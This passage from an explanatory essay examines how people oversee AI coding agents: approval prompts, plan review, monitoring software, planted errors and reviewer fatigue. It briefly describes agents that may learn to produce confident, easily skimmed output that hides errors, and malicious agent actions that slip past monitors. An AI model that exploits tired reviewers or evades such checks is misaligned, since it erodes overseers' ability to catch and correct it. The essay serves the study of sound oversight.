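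Reading everything would take a lot of time, though. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the software misses 17% of these, and a person catches half of what it misses, then the person prevents one accident for about every 11,800 actions they read. At 15 seconds each, that takes 49 hours. This could be worthwhile if an accident would stop a business for a week, but it is far too much for ordinary work, and nobody would stay attentive that long.

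### Asking about fewer things

Asking a person only about actions that are hard to reverse lets them prevent far more accidents per hour of reading. If one action in 50 is hard to reverse, and these include all the dangerous ones, the person would prevent one accident per hour under the same assumptions. Fewer requests should also tire them less, as in Turan's model.

Auto mode allows this approach because users can write rules that make it prompt them about particular commands. Someone has to decide in advance which commands to list, and the software handles unlisted actions as usual. A well-timed prompt can still fail if the person doesn't understand what will happen, as with the command that deleted Grigorev's course platform.

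Willison is more interested in running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Nobody then has to judge whether a harmful action should go ahead, because the agent can't carry it out. But this takes work beforehand. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Someone who uses an agent on the same project every day can spread the setup time over many tasks, while someone with a single unusual task may spend longer on the settings than on the task itself.

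People can also approve a plan instead of each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan without changing the code. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments or approve it. When approving it, they choose whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. In auto mode, the plan may be the last thing they approve until the work is finished.

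Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but this doesn't show that plan approval improves the finished work. In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing a plan sometimes made the result worse. A trial with current agents would have to compare finished work with and without plan approval, and measure the time people spend on the plans.

### Prompts that state the consequence

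An approval prompt can also gather information that the reviewer would otherwise have to look up. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top. The screen then lists the exact action, the history of the files involved and one sentence stating the combined effect. The reviewer can check that sentence by opening the records behind it.

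The facts come from monitoring software that tracks which files the agent used to make others. Because the software doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work, it avoids a weakness of the browser display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the person still has to judge that.

As described earlier, people who saw this screen approved 24% of malicious requests, compared with 33% for people who had the same facts in a chronological log. Adjusting for differences between the requests and participants narrowed the gap to 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer approvals with the screen to 3.8 points more. People found the screen as demanding as the log, and both much more demanding than an ordinary short prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people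 approved seven of 30 requests with the screen and seven of 30 with the log.

In the experiment, the stated consequences were always correct. In real use, the monitoring software has to find them itself, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations (89%). If people approve the malicious requests it misses as often as they approve harmless ones (86%), they would approve about 31% of malicious requests overall, and the screen would lose most of its advantage over the log. Hossain and colleagues propose testing people with deliberately wrong summaries next.

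In another test, the monitoring software ran without a person and blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't assess. With one agent, this reduced the malicious test runs that ended in unauthorised effects from 52 of 120 to six. The agent finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104, but only about 77% when some of its activity was missing from the record.

Combining the two seems promising. The software could block clear violations and, when it can't assess a case, ask a person and explain what is missing. People would then see few requests, though each would probably take longer to answer than an ordinary prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest this design but haven't tested it with people.

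### Results that a machine can check

Automated tests make finished work quicker to check because a computer can run them in seconds. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, but a formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every allowed input. Once proof-checking software accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the program to confirm that property.

Someone still has to decide whether the proven property is the right one. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires proof that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Reading two requirements is much quicker than reading a long program, but a developer who forgets the second can get a valid proof of a useless program.

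Experts disagree about how much of code review this leaves for people. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues that agents can meet all the goals of code review at lower cost and that human review of agents' code has become the bottleneck. Crosley replies in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that somebody has to decide what "correct" means for every change that matters before an agent can check the code against it. Crosley runs an automated review process himself but objects to treating human judgement as a rare exception, used only when an agent flags a problem.

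Others would have people focus on that earlier decision. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* recommends that people review specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria (the conditions a result must meet) instead of 500-line changes. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, similarly wants specifications detailed enough that correctness can be checked.

This seems right for requirements that people can state precisely, but it doesn't establish that agents can replace human reviewers. Monperrus says researchers still need to compare how many defects agents and people find, and to check whether different agents miss the same ones. Until they have done both, the claim that the drawbacks of human review outweigh its benefits is partly a forecast.

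Tests and proofs can also miss qualities that nobody wrote down. Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review*, wants review to catch code that has become too tangled for a person or an agent to change. Such code can pass every test and still slow down later work. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Quality*, recommends using automatic checks, such as security scans and performance tests, and deliberately choosing which code people should review.

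The time saved depends on how often someone can reuse the checks. If writing and reviewing acceptance criteria takes 15 minutes and cuts the checking of an hour-long task from ten minutes to three, the criteria save time overall from the third task onwards. For a one-off task, reading the result would be quicker. Some checks also require human judgment. Software could confirm that every figure in the analyst's research note matches a transcript, but the analyst would still have to decide whether the note had left out something important.

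### The effect of oversight on the overseer

All of these designs leave some decisions to people, so they depend on people still being able to make those decisions well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues begin by arguing that users have to supervise an agent while also trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users rely on shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

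Over time, users also lose practice at the underlying work, as Bainbridge described in industrial automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could change the agents too. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce more output like that, which would make later errors harder to notice.

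The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Several experiments show that people miss agents' errors, but these experiments last hours at most, so they can't show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of that loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into older automation and other uses of AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity is a very indirect measure of whether someone can catch an agent's mistake. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility.

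They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. This explains why the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more defects after seeing which ones they had missed.

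They partly agree with a second objection, that better displays and records will solve the problem. But a better display can't relieve a reviewer's fatigue or make up for missing expertise. For those problems, they propose changing how organisations assign and schedule the work.

### Planted errors, rotation, separate roles and practice

Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and list more than 20 measures, but they don't test them on people who supervise agents. Four of the measures are useful to compare because they don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

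An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. If the catch rate falls, the employer could give the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An employer could therefore nearly double the same reviewers' catch rate by planting more obvious errors.

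Planted errors also take a while to show anything about one person. If a reviewer who normally catches 44% gets one planted error each working day, they should catch about nine in a month. If their ability halves, they should catch four or five, which is only just outside the range that chance would explain. A decline across a whole team shows up sooner. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

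Rotation moves reviewers to other tasks before their attention fades. Bainbridge reported that people can stay attentive only briefly to a source of information where little happens. But even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so rotating them would have helped little. Rotation makes more sense for reviewers who start out good at the job, though each new reviewer needs time to learn the context.

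Separating roles means that the person who approves the work isn't the one who benefits from its approval. OpenAI does the same with software, using a separate agent for approvals because the working agent is under pressure to finish the task. With human reviewers, separation adds work. Greiler points out in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that the developer who directed the agent can review its work immediately, while a colleague first has to reconstruct what happened. But the colleague is more likely to question the original request, since they didn't write it.

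In *SCOPE*, Greiler proposes up to four stages of review, including one by an agent, one by the developer and one by an independent person. Changes get more scrutiny only if they need it, so an independent reviewer doesn't have to look at every corrected typo. The proposal relies on someone recognising early which changes need more scrutiny.

Reviewers can practise by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. The case for this rests on the general finding that unused skills fade, and on models such as Huang and Vishnoi's. A direct test would have two groups review an agent's work for several months, with only one group practising by hand, and then compare how many planted errors each group catches. Recruiting participants might be hard, since many developers in METR's second experiment refused to work without AI.

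### Paying for the extra checks

These measures could add the kind of overhead that made people skip checks in the first place. Monperrus already regards human review as the bottleneck, and these measures call for more of it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

They respond by treating expert attention as scarce and using less of it elsewhere. Besides the four measures above, they recommend setting clear limits within which an agent can act without approval, automating checks that don't need judgement, and reviewing related actions in one batch. The time saved on routine approvals could offset the time the other measures take.

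In the earlier worked example, someone who delegates and checks hour-long tasks can finish about 80 in a 40-hour week. The frequencies in the table are invented.

| Measure | How often | Extra minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing planted errors, ten minutes each | Once a day | 50 |
| Independent review, 20 minutes each including context | One task in 20 | 80 |
| Doing a task by hand instead of delegating it | Once a week | 31 |

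The total is 161 minutes, or just under 7% of the week, plus the time someone spends preparing the planted errors. If automatic approval removes 100 prompts a day that the person used to read for 15 seconds each, it saves 125 minutes a week, which offsets most of the total. Someone who used to click through each prompt in two seconds saves only about 17 minutes, so almost all of the total is new overhead for them.

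Whether the measures are worth using depends on how many more errors people catch with them. If an agent fails 20% of the time, 16 of the 80 results are wrong. Raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 70% would then catch 1.6 more a week. The measures would save time overall if a missed error takes up at least 100 minutes more than a caught one. If the agent fails only 2% of the time, the threshold rises to about 17 hours.

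Workers may skip the measures even when they are worthwhile, because the worker spends the 161 minutes while the employer or a client avoids the loss. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to replace targets that reward volume of output with rewards for careful review. An employer who adds planted errors and independent reviews but keeps the target of 80 tasks a week would leave workers less time to check each task.
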